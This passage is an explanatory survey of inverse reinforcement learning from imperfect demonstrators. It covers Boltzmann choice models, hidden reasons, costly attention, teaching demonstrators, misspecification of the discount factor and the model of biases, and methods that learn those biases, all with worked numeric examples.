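The opposite error is also possible. If the demonstrator follows a softmax over Q* with β = 1 and takes B 86% of the time, B is better than A by 1.80. A learner that assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator will then choose A and do worse than the demonstrator. The two kinds of demonstrator behave identically in this environment, but removing nine of the ten options after B would distinguish them. The soft-optimal demonstrator would then take B only 38% of the time, while the other would still take it 86% of the time.

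## Is the randomness a mistake, or a reason the observer cannot see?

A courier who takes the high street instead of the canal path one morning may have made a mistake, or may have seen ice on the path that the observer doesn't know about. The Boltzmann formula can describe either courier. A learner that always takes the canal path improves on the careless courier but may do worse than the well-informed one.

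### The same choices, two different returns

Suppose a demonstrator chooses between action A, worth 1, and action B, worth 0, and takes A 73.1% of the time, as the formula predicts for β = 1. If every choice of B is a mistake, the demonstrator earns 0.731 on average. The greedy policy always takes A and earns 1.

Now suppose the demonstrator never makes a mistake. On each occasion, each action carries an extra reward or cost that the demonstrator can see and the observer can't, and the demonstrator picks the action with the highest total. If the extras are independent, average zero and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the demonstrator still takes A 73.1% of the time. But their average reward is now ln(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.313, because they tend to pick an action when its extra is high. The greedy policy takes A whatever the extras are, so it still earns 1 on average.

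| | If B is a mistake | If B has an unseen reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.731 | 1.313 |
| Clone that matches the frequencies | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Greedy policy | 1 | 1 |

So the same data are consistent with the greedy policy doing 0.27 better than the demonstrator or 0.31 worse. It beats the clone in both cases, because the clone takes B as often as the demonstrator does but not on the right occasions. The greedy policy is therefore the better way to use the inferred reward, but we can't tell from the choices whether it should replace the demonstrator.

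Kang proves the two facts behind the figure of 1.313. The average best total is the logarithm of the summed exponentials, and the average extra on a chosen action is minus the logarithm of that action's probability. The extra averages 0.313 when the demonstrator takes A and 1.313 when they take B, so the total averages 1.313 either way. Over all choices the extras average 0.582, which is the entropy of the choice. Rawat and Rust make the same point about the entropy bonus in the soft-optimal model. In the economists' version, the bonus equals the expected reward from circumstances that only the demonstrator observes.

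Both explanations may be partly true. If a fraction f of each extra is real and the rest is misjudgement, the demonstrator earns 0.731 + 0.582f, which exceeds the greedy policy's return when f is above 0.46. The learner therefore loses its advantage even if unseen reasons account for only about half of the apparent noise.

### Where the exponential comes from

The psychologist Duncan Luce published his choice axiom in 1959. According to an account of his career in Decision Science News, the axiom implies a ratio rule. If each option has a positive strength, the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. When the strengths are exp(βQ*), this is the Boltzmann formula. The rule describes how often people choose each option, but not why. Rawat and Rust interpret Ramachandran and Amir's use of the formula as a model of error, in which the demonstrator tries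 to optimise and sometimes fails.

An older theory, by Louis Thurstone, does include a mechanism, in which each option produces a randomly varying impression and the person picks the option with the strongest one. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* shows that the two theories agree if the impressions vary independently with a Gumbel distribution. For choices between two options, other distributions work too, but with three options only the Gumbel does. Even a perfect match to the Gumbel wouldn't show whether the variation is an error of perception or a real change in what the options are worth.

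Economists usually assume that the hidden reason is real. Rawat and Rust trace this approach to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices, which Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987. In Rust's model, the demonstrator follows a fixed rule and always picks the best action. Their choices look random only because the observer doesn't see all the information they used. The model uses the Gumbel distribution mainly for convenience, since it gives simple formulas where a normal distribution would require heavy computation. It also assumes that the unseen factors are independent from one period to the next, which would be false if the ice on the canal path lasted all week.

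Rust's demonstrator also anticipates future extras, so they value a state with many options, one of which will probably suit them when they get there. Their values are therefore Q_soft rather than Q*. In the earlier example, where A gave a reward of 1 and B led to ten options worth 0.5 each, the soft-optimal demonstrator earned 0.57, and a learner that inferred the reward correctly earned 1. If the demonstrator was responding to reasons the observer could not see, their return, counting the extras, was ln(e¹ + e^2.80) = 2.96, about three times the learner's.

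A person may also choose the worse action because finding the best one takes effort. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, model a decision-maker who trades expected utility against the cost of processing information. In the simplest version, the person starts with probabilities p₀(a) and pays to move away from them, choosing the probabilities p(a) that maximise

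Σ p(a)Q(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p₀(a)).

In the solution, p(a) is proportional to p₀(a) exp(βQ(a)). If the person starts out indifferent between the actions, this is the Boltzmann formula, and a higher β means that thinking takes less effort.

In the two-action example, tossing a coin would earn 0.5. Thinking raises the demonstrator's reward to 0.731 but takes effort equivalent to 0.111 in reward, so the net return is 0.620. Taking A every time would require effort equivalent to 0.693, and the net return would fall to 0.307. It is therefore sensible for the demonstrator to choose B sometimes, even though B is the worse action. A learner that can compute with little effort can still improve on the demonstrator by always taking A, which earns 0.27 more reward and saves the demonstrator the 0.111 of effort.

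In Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, the demonstrator puts effort into studying the payoffs before choosing, for example by deciding how many questions to ask. The resulting choice probabilities depend on prior beliefs as well as true payoffs. Suppose A is better than B by 1, but the demonstrator's prior beliefs give B four times the weight of A. With β = 1, the demonstrator then takes B 60% of the time, so their most frequent action is a systematic mistake. Rawat and Rust note that this model covers only a single choice. For a sequence, we would also have to track what the demonstrator learns along the way.

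In general, an observer can't tell from the shape of the choice curve whether the randomness comes from costly attention or unseen reasons. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove that, for a fixed set of prior beliefs, a model of costly attention can reproduce any model that adds an unseen term to each option's value, given a suitable measure of the cost of information.

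Finally, the randomness may describe only the observer's uncertainty. Maximum entropy methods choose the distribution that fits the data while assuming as little else as possible, following an argument the physicist Edwin Jaynes made in 1957. The observer then has no particular reason to attribute the variation in choices to carelessness, hidden tastes or effort. Rawat and Rust write that Ziebart and colleagues argued for a probabilistic model partly because demonstrations are noisy and partly because the features miss things the expert cares about. The learner can improve on the demonstrator where the variation is noise, but not where a choice depended on a missing feature.

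### Demonstrators who know more or less than the observer

Suppose that crossing the courier's bridge gives a reward of 10 on a dry morning and 0 on an icy one, while the detour always gives 6. One morning in ten is icy, and the courier takes the detour on exactly those mornings, for an average reward of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. A learner that has no data on the ice treats the detours as mistakes, because the courier crosses 90% of the time. It always crosses and averages 9. If the learner can also observe the ice, it can average 9.6, but no more, because the courier was already making the best choice.

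Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the Alignment Forum, describe how a learner can infer the wrong reward by underestimating or overestimating what a person knows. A plan that looks irrational may be optimal for someone who knows more than the learner assumes. Someone who knows less may walk to a café that has already closed. If the learner assumes that they knew the opening hours, it will infer that they wanted a walk. If it allows for the false belief, it can recommend a café that is open, and so outperform the demonstrator. The choice to take an ineffective drug is harder to interpret, because the person may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill or want the side effects.

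We make a similar error if we misjudge which actions are available. If we think someone could have taken an action that was impossible for them, we may conclude that they disliked it.

Long plans are also easy to misread. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a small error in how it links the tasks to the goal could lower its accuracy below 99%. A learner that selects models by predictive accuracy would then prefer the wrong reward, and a policy that optimises it would keep doing the boring task forever.

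The details of how the person makes decisions might reveal the goal. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but point out that simple models have sometimes predicted better than models closer to the true mechanism. The available data also make the goal harder to infer, because internet services have many short records of different people and fewer long records of one person. Even the long records mostly cover what happens online, so a service may record a student reading course notes but miss the exam and the internship that followed.

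People also plan in large steps. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives the example of someone crossing a city who considers walking or taking a taxi but never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle. A learner that assumes the person compared every option may conclude that they like sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan's model applies the Boltzmann formula to whole routines as well as single actions. Since the observer sees only the actions, the model adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of routines that could have produced them.

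They tested it on a simulated taxi driver who sometimes took familiar but indirect routes, such as driving to their workplace first and then to a landmark next door. The learner had to infer which grid squares the driver could enter without penalty. The standard Bayesian method failed on these trips, while the version that included the driver's routines remained accurate. It kept its advantage even when given only vague information about those routines. The new model was also much better at predicting the targets of people playing Wikispeedia, a game of reaching a given Wikipedia article by following links. But the number of possible explanations for a trip can grow exponentially with the number of places a routine might lead to.

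### Demonstrators who act inefficiently in order to teach

A demonstrator who knows that someone is watching may take a longer route to make the goal clearer. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model this in two stages. An observer who assumes an ordinary Boltzmann-rational demonstrator sees a path j and assigns a probability P(R|j) to each reward R. A teacher then chooses paths that lead this observer to the true reward:

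P(teacher shows j) ∝ P(R|j)^α.

A higher α means that the teacher more strongly favours the most informative paths.

In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues had 60 people move through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The others, the teachers, earned a bonus based on how well a partner who didn't know where the reward was performed after watching their moves. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people approached from the side that best ruled out the alternatives. The teachers did so on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task.

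The second experiment, with another 60 people, used tiles in three colours, each either safe or worth −2 points. Teachers visited more kinds of safe tile and often looped between them. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. The teaching model explained this behaviour better than a noisier version of the ordinary model did. The teachers' detours took extra steps, but the teachers earned as many points as the other group.

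A standard maximum-likelihood IRL algorithm inferred the rewards more accurately from the teachers' paths, even though it assumed they were just doing the task. A loop over orange tiles is good evidence that orange is safe, whatever the teacher's reason for looping. The gain in accuracy might not hold if each step carried a penalty, because the algorithm could then mistake the loops for carelessness or a liking for orange.

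Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, show that it is riskier for a learner to assume a person is teaching than to assume they aren't. Suppose a robot must learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching uses the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement. Starting from even odds, a robot that sees someone on the pavement should give a one in three chance that grass is allowed if the person isn't teaching, and no chance if they are. A robot that wrongly assumes teaching can therefore become certain that grass is forbidden when it is allowed, whereas the opposite mistake only leaves it less certain than it should be.

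Milli and Dragan prove a general version for any game in which person and robot share the same payoff. Write U(person, robot) for that payoff, and call a person or robot "literal" if they ignore teaching:

U(teacher, teaching-aware) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, teaching-aware).

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the person it assumes. The middle one holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. So interpreting a teacher literally is never worse than interpreting a literal person as a teacher.

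On the data from the tile experiment, the literal robot inferred the reward slightly more accurately even from people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that people varied. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those not asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of teachers, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell to 90% but was still higher than the literal robot's, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways.

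A more accurate model of the teachers' behaviour didn't help the robot either. Milli and Dragan give an example of how this can happen, with two goals and three possible behaviours:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times seen with goal 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times seen with goal 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models' prediction for goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| First model's prediction for goal 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
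| Second model's prediction for goal 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as the second does. But goal 2 is twice as common as goal 1, and if the learner assumes they are equally common, it is undecided whenever it sees y under the first model, while under the second it correctly favours goal 2. The probability of inferring all nine goals correctly is 1/8 with the first model and 4/27 with the second. The second model does better only because its error offsets the learner's error about how common the goals are. A real learner's assumptions may also contain errors that offset each other, so correcting one of them can make the inferred reward worse.

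### What evidence could separate the explanations?

Removing options from the environment can distinguish a demonstrator who follows Q* from one who follows Q_soft, as in the example with ten options after B. But Kang proves that unseen extras and a taste for randomness are "statistically indistinguishable" in every environment, so no experiment that records only states and actions can tell them apart.

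We can test for costly attention by changing what the demonstrator believes while leaving the payoffs alone. After we tell the courier that the high street is usually faster, they should take it more often if they save effort by relying on prior beliefs, but not if they already know the conditions on both routes. We can also split the detour round the bridge into two equally muddy routes. The Boltzmann formula predicts that this will nearly double the rate of detours. In Matějka and McKay's model, duplicates count as one option, so the rate should stay the same.

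Extra time should also reduce the number of worse choices if they come from haste or the effort of thinking, but should make no difference if the courier is avoiding ice. If the choices don't change, that wouldn't prove the courier had a good reason, because more thought doesn't always correct a false belief.

We could also ask the courier to review a week of their routes and mark the ones they would change. They would probably correct a slip and defend a detour round the ice. But people can invent reasons afterwards, so it may be better to have them plan the same trips again, with the same information, before showing them the routes they took.

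The most direct test is to record what the demonstrator saw. If ice predicts the detours, adding it to the state makes the courier's choices look less random, and the learner can respond to it too. But a variable that predicts detours isn't necessarily a good reason for them, because tiredness may predict them too. Ice changes the value of crossing the bridge, so the learner should copy the courier's response to it. If tiredness only causes the courier to make more mistakes, the learner should ignore it.

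## What happens when the demonstrator's mistakes are systematic?

Suppose a task consists of one choice between option A, which gives a reward of 1, and option B, which gives 0. A demonstrator who takes A 60% of the time earns 0.6 on average. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers that A's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so it always takes A and earns 1.

Now suppose the demonstrator takes A only 40% of the time and earns 0.4. The same learner infers that B is better by 0.41, always takes B and earns 0. It would earn 0.5 if it ignored the demonstrations and tossed a coin. More data makes the learner worse, because it chooses correctly only when A happens to be in the majority. The chance of that is 25% with 11 demonstrations and 2% with 101.

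The best action only needs to be the demonstrator's most common choice, even if it makes up less than half of all choices. If the demonstrator takes A 40% of the time and each of two failing actions 30% of the time, the learner always takes A, raising the success rate from 40% to 100%.

A learner that copies one systematic mistake can still outperform the demonstrator overall. Suppose there are ten separate choices worth 1 point each, and the demonstrator is right 60% of the time on nine of them and 40% on the tenth. The demonstrator averages 5.8 points and the learner gets 9. But if the task counts as a success only if all ten choices are right, the demonstrator succeeds on 0.4% of attempts and the learner never does.

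The learner may even get all ten right if it knows that the same feature decides every choice. It can then pool the data, in which the better option leads by 58% to 42%. But if six of the ten choices were systematic mistakes, the better option would have only 48% of the pooled data, and the learner would get all ten wrong, including the four without systematic mistakes.

### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

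Skalse and Abate (2023) work out exactly which departures from the Boltzmann model are harmless. Their learner has unlimited data and no restriction on the reward. It looks for a reward under which a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would behave as observed, but the real demonstrator may follow some other rule that gives every action a nonzero probability.

If a learner assumes that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, the reward it infers is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward exactly when, in every state, the demonstrator's most frequent actions are the optimal ones. This is because the learner can fit any such demonstrator's policy and always rates the most frequent action highest.

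The exponential shape therefore matters little for finding the best policy. No single β fits the real courier, but their most frequent choices are right, so the learner finds the best route. The learner also finds the best policy from a demonstrator who chooses at random on one occasion in ten and perfectly otherwise. It may not do so from a soft-optimal demonstrator, because the entropy bonus can make a worse action the most frequent one. Skalse and Abate find that a learner that assumes a perfect demonstrator tolerates no departure from that assumption.

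Ranking all the policies correctly is much harder. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model guarantees a correct ranking despite an error in β only if every other part of the model is correct. For the soft-optimal model, the only harmless error is in the weight on entropy.

In the courier example with β = 1, the learner infers a gap of 1.39 at the depot and 2.20 at the bridge, when the true gaps are 1 and 4. A policy that always takes the canal path but goes round the bridge half the time has a true return of 7.2, less than the 8 available on the high street. Under the inferred reward, its return is 0.4 higher than the high street's. This error does no harm as long as the courier can always cross the bridge, but it could mislead a learner that has to choose between imperfect policies.

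### A wrong discount factor or a wrong map

The learner also makes assumptions about the discount factor and about where each action leads. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies if either assumption is wrong.

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational courier with β = 1 uses a discount factor of 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.95. One reward that fits the courier's behaviour under this assumption gives 100 for crossing the bridge, 96 for going round, −86 for the canal path and 8 for the high street. With a discount factor of 0.95, the canal path is worth −86 + 0.95 × 100 = 9. That is 1 more than the high street, and crossing the bridge is worth 4 more than going round, which matches the courier's behaviour. With the correct factor of 0.9, the canal path is worth only 4. A policy that optimises this reward with the correct factor therefore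 takes the high street and earns 8, while the courier averages 8.68.

A learner that also plans with a discount factor of 0.95 takes the canal path and crosses, which is the right policy. Its two errors cancel because, with an unrestricted reward and an unchanged environment, it again takes the demonstrator's most frequent action. The theorem is about whether the reward is right, so a wrong reward harms the policy only when someone uses it with a different discount factor or in a different environment, or restricts the reward so that the errors no longer cancel.

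Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how large such errors can be. They use a distance between rewards that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, which means they are nearly unrelated. If the distance is small, optimising one reward can't lead to a much worse result under the other.

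They show that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, removes every guarantee of a distance below 0.5. Their example is an agent on a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move, which also averages 1. If both functions give the same values with opposite signs for leftward moves, observing the agent on the slippery grid can't distinguish them. On a dry grid, where every move is straight, the first function favors going right and the second favors going left.

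Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as misleading. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour changes continuously with reward in a model, and the observed policy is slightly off, the model can't guarantee any distance below 1 between the inferred reward and the true one. In the two-option task, a demonstrator who takes A 50.1% of the time seems to prefer A, and one who takes it 49.9% of the time seems to prefer B, so almost identical policies lead to opposite inferred rewards.

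These are worst-case results, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9001 instead of 0.9, the inferred reward for crossing the bridge has to exceed 10,000 before the optimal route changes. If we know that no reward is above 20, this error can shift the value of the canal path by at most 0.002. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still among them. Modest knowledge of the rewards can make small errors in the discount factor harmless, but it helps much less when the demonstrator usually makes the wrong choice.

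### Preferences that reverse

People often appear to discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of, for example, 1/(1 + t). In their later paper on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate describe someone deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits afterwards and 0 for going home. At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

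Someone who doesn't foresee this change will join and then go home. Someone who does foresee it won't join, and someone who sticks to the original plan will join and exercise. With exponential discounting, all three would behave the same way.

Suppose the person doesn't foresee the change and makes noisy choices with β = 1. They join 73% of the time and, after joining, exercise 27% of the time. A learner that assumes exponential discounting infers that joining is worth 1 in itself and that exercise, including its benefits, is worth −1. The learner's optimal policy is therefore to join and go home every time. By the person's valuation at the start, this policy is worth −1, while the person's own choices average −0.34.

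Knowing the correct form of discounting doesn't settle the matter. Under the person's actual rule, these two rewards produce identical behaviour:

| Action | True reward | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Join | −1 | 1 |
| Exercise | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 |

Without discounting, the best policy under the true reward is to join and exercise, for a total of 13, while under the alternative it is to join and go home. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment where every run ends within a fixed number of steps, each reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with factor γ. The exception is when the person's own discounting rule gives a reward one step away a relative weight of exactly γ.

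It is also unclear what counts as a mistake. At the start, the person would call skipping the exercise a mistake, but at the gym they would not. Skalse and Abate point out that, when preferences reverse, there is no longer an unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another. Anyone designing a learner to outperform this person has to decide which of the person's valuations to use.

### Better prediction is not enough

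In a post on the Alignment Forum, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that to outperform people, a learner needs a model of their mistakes. If it only learns to predict people perfectly and then acts on its predictions, it will imitate them exactly. To do better, it has to discard part of their behaviour, and the model of mistakes determines which part.

Christiano illustrates the difficulty with what he calls the easy goal inference problem. Suppose we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He considers it wide open, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

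We can't choose between models here in the usual way, by comparing how well they predict behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-option task takes A exactly 60% of the time. A learner that reproduces this earns 0.6. It earns 1 if we also assume that the rarer choice is the mistake, and 0 if we assume that the more common choice is. Both assumptions are consistent with the same 60%, so we can't find out which is right by collecting more behavioural data.

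Christiano's argument needs some qualification, because the learner can replace a detailed model of mistakes with a crude assumption, such as that the most popular chess move is usually good or that collisions are bad. But the learner still needs some information that isn't in the demonstrations.

Christiano also doubts that anyone can write down a general model of human mistakes. In his view, people aren't rational agents with added noise. If we asked what the human brain is optimising, he thinks the most likely principled answer would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what we want to know. Progress in cognitive science might only show that the question wasn't well defined.

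### Could simplicity separate values from biases?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we cannot find a person's values by looking for the simplest explanation of their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The Boltzmann formula with a given β is one such planner.

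Any reward can explain any behaviour if we can choose the planner freely, since we can pick one that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour we observed. Observing the demonstrator in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because such a planner can also reproduce what they do in each new one.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument has three steps:

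1. We can compute the behaviour by running the planner on the reward, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Some absurd explanations need only a few lines of code beyond a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest possible.
3. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back, the behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

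A reasonable explanation, by contrast, should be more complex than the absurd ones, because it includes judgements about the person's biases. In the two-option task, where the demonstrator takes A 60% of the time, the explanations look like this:

| Explanation | What the learner does | Return if A is better |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A and makes mistakes | Takes A | 1 |
| Prefers B and usually picks what they like less | Takes B | 0 |
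| Acts from habit and has no preference | Has no reason to choose | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Wants exactly what they choose each time | Copies the demonstrator | 0.6 |

The first two rows are the same Boltzmann model with the signs of β and Q reversed, because (−β) × (−Q) = βQ. So if we require β to be positive, we are assuming that people tend to choose what they want. This assumption isn't needed for simplicity, and it leads to the wrong answer when the demonstrator takes A 40% of the time.

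If we assume nothing about the planner, the learner also can't guarantee a low loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that every policy has some reward under which it loses at least half the largest loss possible for any policy and reward. In the two-option task, the largest possible loss is 1. Choosing by coin toss has an expected loss of 0.5 whichever option is better, and no policy can guarantee less.

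The simplicity argument isn't a complete proof. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann claim their result only for "reasonable" languages, which nobody has managed to define, and they call these versions of the result semi-formal. But the reversed explanation is hard to avoid, since any sensible language can express a minus sign briefly.

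Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which it can't derive from observation alone. They also note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that we share many of these assumptions. Asking demonstrators which choices they regret doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because their answers are also behaviour that we have to interpret.

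### Narrow tasks and known biases

Christiano accepts that a simple model of mistakes can be good enough in a narrow domain where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another. He thinks it probably won't work for designing a city or running a company. Skalse and Abate's condition helps explain why it can work for driving, since the model doesn't have to predict how often a driver makes each mistake, as long as the best action is the most common one. Developers can also check fairly quickly whether the car arrives safely, while the flaws in a city plan may take decades to become apparent.

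For less favourable cases, researchers have added known biases to the model. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman that uses Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting and planning only a few steps ahead. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes related methods, such as that of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020), that allow for limits on how much a person can think through. In such methods, the learner proposes both a reward and a bias, then calculates how likely the observed actions would be if both were correct.

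In the gym example, suppose we know that membership has a reward of −1. Let x be the reward for exercising and y the reward for the benefits. If the demonstrator is a hyperbolic discounter who doesn't foresee the reversal, the choices at the gym imply that x + y/2 = −1, and the choices at the start imply that −1 + x/2 + y/3 = 1. The only solution is x = −16 and y = 30, which is the true reward, so the learner can recommend joining and exercising.

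Knowing the price would also show that exponential discounting is the wrong model, because under it a person who would rather go home than exercise has no reason to pay for membership. The model would predict that they join 27% of the time instead of 73%. But the correct solution depends on both the price and the exact form of the bias, so the learner has replaced one assumption about the person with two that are more specific.

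### How a bias can reveal more about the reward

A bias isn't always an obstacle. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a learner with the right model can sometimes infer more from a biased demonstrator than from a perfectly rational one. They used simulated demonstrators, because nobody can assign a bias to a real person or be certain of that person's true reward. They created each bias by changing one part of the calculation that a rational agent uses to value its actions:

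| Part changed | Simulated bias |
|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Boltzmann noise |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism, pessimism or a mistaken sense of control |
| Size of rewards | Giving losses a different weight from gains |
| Adding up rewards | Caring mainly about the best moment |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting |

The first experiment used 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner knew the demonstrator's bias and calculated the exact posterior over the rewards. With runs of 30 steps, every bias except the altered weighting of losses and gains had at least one setting that led to better inference than perfect rationality. A certain level of optimism worked best. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

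Chan and colleagues simulated a demonstrator merging into traffic. They varied how many steps ahead it planned and used four possible rewards with different preferences for speed. Identifying the correct reward would take 1.39 nats of information.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained | Learner's normalised return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.856 |

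The demonstrator who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under every reward, so the learner found out almost nothing about which reward it had. The more short-sighted demonstrators left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, so their choice narrowed the four possible rewards to about two. The returns come from a second inference method and don't correspond exactly to how much the learner found out, since it did best when the demonstrator planned five steps ahead. They also measure only the learner's performance, without comparing it to the demonstrator's.

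The results were much worse when the learner had the wrong model. Chan and colleagues had it assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 for demonstrators with other biases. The inferences could be so poor that keeping the prior and ignoring the behaviour would have been better. In one grid example, a short-sighted demonstrator went to a nearby reward because a larger one was too far away for them to consider. The learner inferred that the distant reward couldn't be much larger.

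The two-option task shows how making an inference can be worse than making no inference. Suppose the learner starts with even odds on whether A or B is better by 0.41, and sees the demonstrator choose A 40 times out of 100. With β = 1, the odds become about 3,300 to one in favour of B. Chan and colleagues measured inference by how much probability the learner gave to the true reward, a measure that heavily penalises this kind of confident error.

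An imperfect model of the bias can still help. In many of the simulations, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So could a learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon. However, Chan and colleagues say that a learner needs a precise model to benefit from a bias. Their learners also chose among small sets of candidate rewards, a restriction that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument doesn't allow.

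### Learning the bias from examples

If we don't know what mistakes people make, we can try to learn them from tasks where we know what people want. Schwarzer and colleagues describe an early method by Shah and colleagues (2019) that trains a neural network on pairs of rewards and policies to predict how a demonstrator will behave under a given reward. Given a new policy, the learner adjusts a candidate reward until the network's prediction matches that policy. Chan and colleagues report that the method was only slightly better than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and that Shah and colleagues attributed this to the network being less reliable than exact planning.

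Supervised Reward Inference, the method that Schwarzer and colleagues propose, skips the model of behaviour and learns to predict rewards directly:

1. For each training task, researchers collect examples of someone's behaviour and a set of states with known rewards. The person needn't have visited those states.
2. One neural network turns the examples of behaviour into a short numerical description of the task.
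3. A second network takes that description and a state, and predicts the reward there.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error of the predictions.
5. For a new task, the learner observes only the behaviour, predicts the rewards and finds a policy that optimises them.

The demonstrator doesn't have to be rational, or even attempt the task. Pointing at an object would work, provided the training data include people pointing at things they want. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, the method makes the best possible use of the behaviour it is given. In their experiments, it scored close to the maximum on a test that Shah and colleagues designed for suboptimal demonstrators. On simulated robot tasks such as reaching for an object, it inferred rewards from arbitrarily bad demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations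 allowed.

In the two-option task, such a learner could succeed even when the demonstrator is right only 40% of the time. If it has seen many similar tasks with known rewards, it can learn that the option chosen less often is usually the better one. It would then choose A and earn 1. But if the next demonstrator is right 60% of the time, the same rule leads it to choose B and earn 0. The method relies on demonstrators behaving the same way in training and in use.

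This method of learning the demonstrator's mistakes also needs the true rewards for the training tasks, which are hard to get. Chan and colleagues explain that people's reports of what they want may be biased too, and that inferring the rewards from behaviour brings back the original problem. Researchers can avoid this by assigning the goals themselves, for example by paying people to collect points in a game, but they then have to assume that people make the same mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

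## What if the demonstrator's rationality is guessed wrongly, or differs between demonstrators?

A learner usually has to assume a value of β before the demonstrator's rationality is known. With one demonstrator and an unrestricted reward, a wrong value only rescales the inferred reward, and Skalse and Abate proved that this leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

An error in β is harmful when the size of the rewards matters as well as their order. This happens if the learner has a prior or a limit on the rewards, or if it combines data from several demonstrators.

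### Priors and limits

Suppose that before seeing any choices we expect option B to be better than option A by 1, give or take 1. (Formally, the prior on Q(A) − Q(B) is a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1.) The demonstrator then takes A three times out of four. The posterior has a single peak, so we can tell which side of zero it is on from its slope at zero. The data push the gap up by β(n_A − n_B)/2, where n_A and n_B count the choices, and the prior pushes it down by 1. The learner therefore prefers A exactly when

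β(n_A − n_B)/2 > 1.

With three choices of A and one of B, the learner picks A if it assumes β > 1, so it picks A at β = 2 and B at β = 0.5. With 75 choices of A and 25 of B, it picks A for any assumed β above 0.04, so a wrong guess about β matters much less when there is plenty of data.

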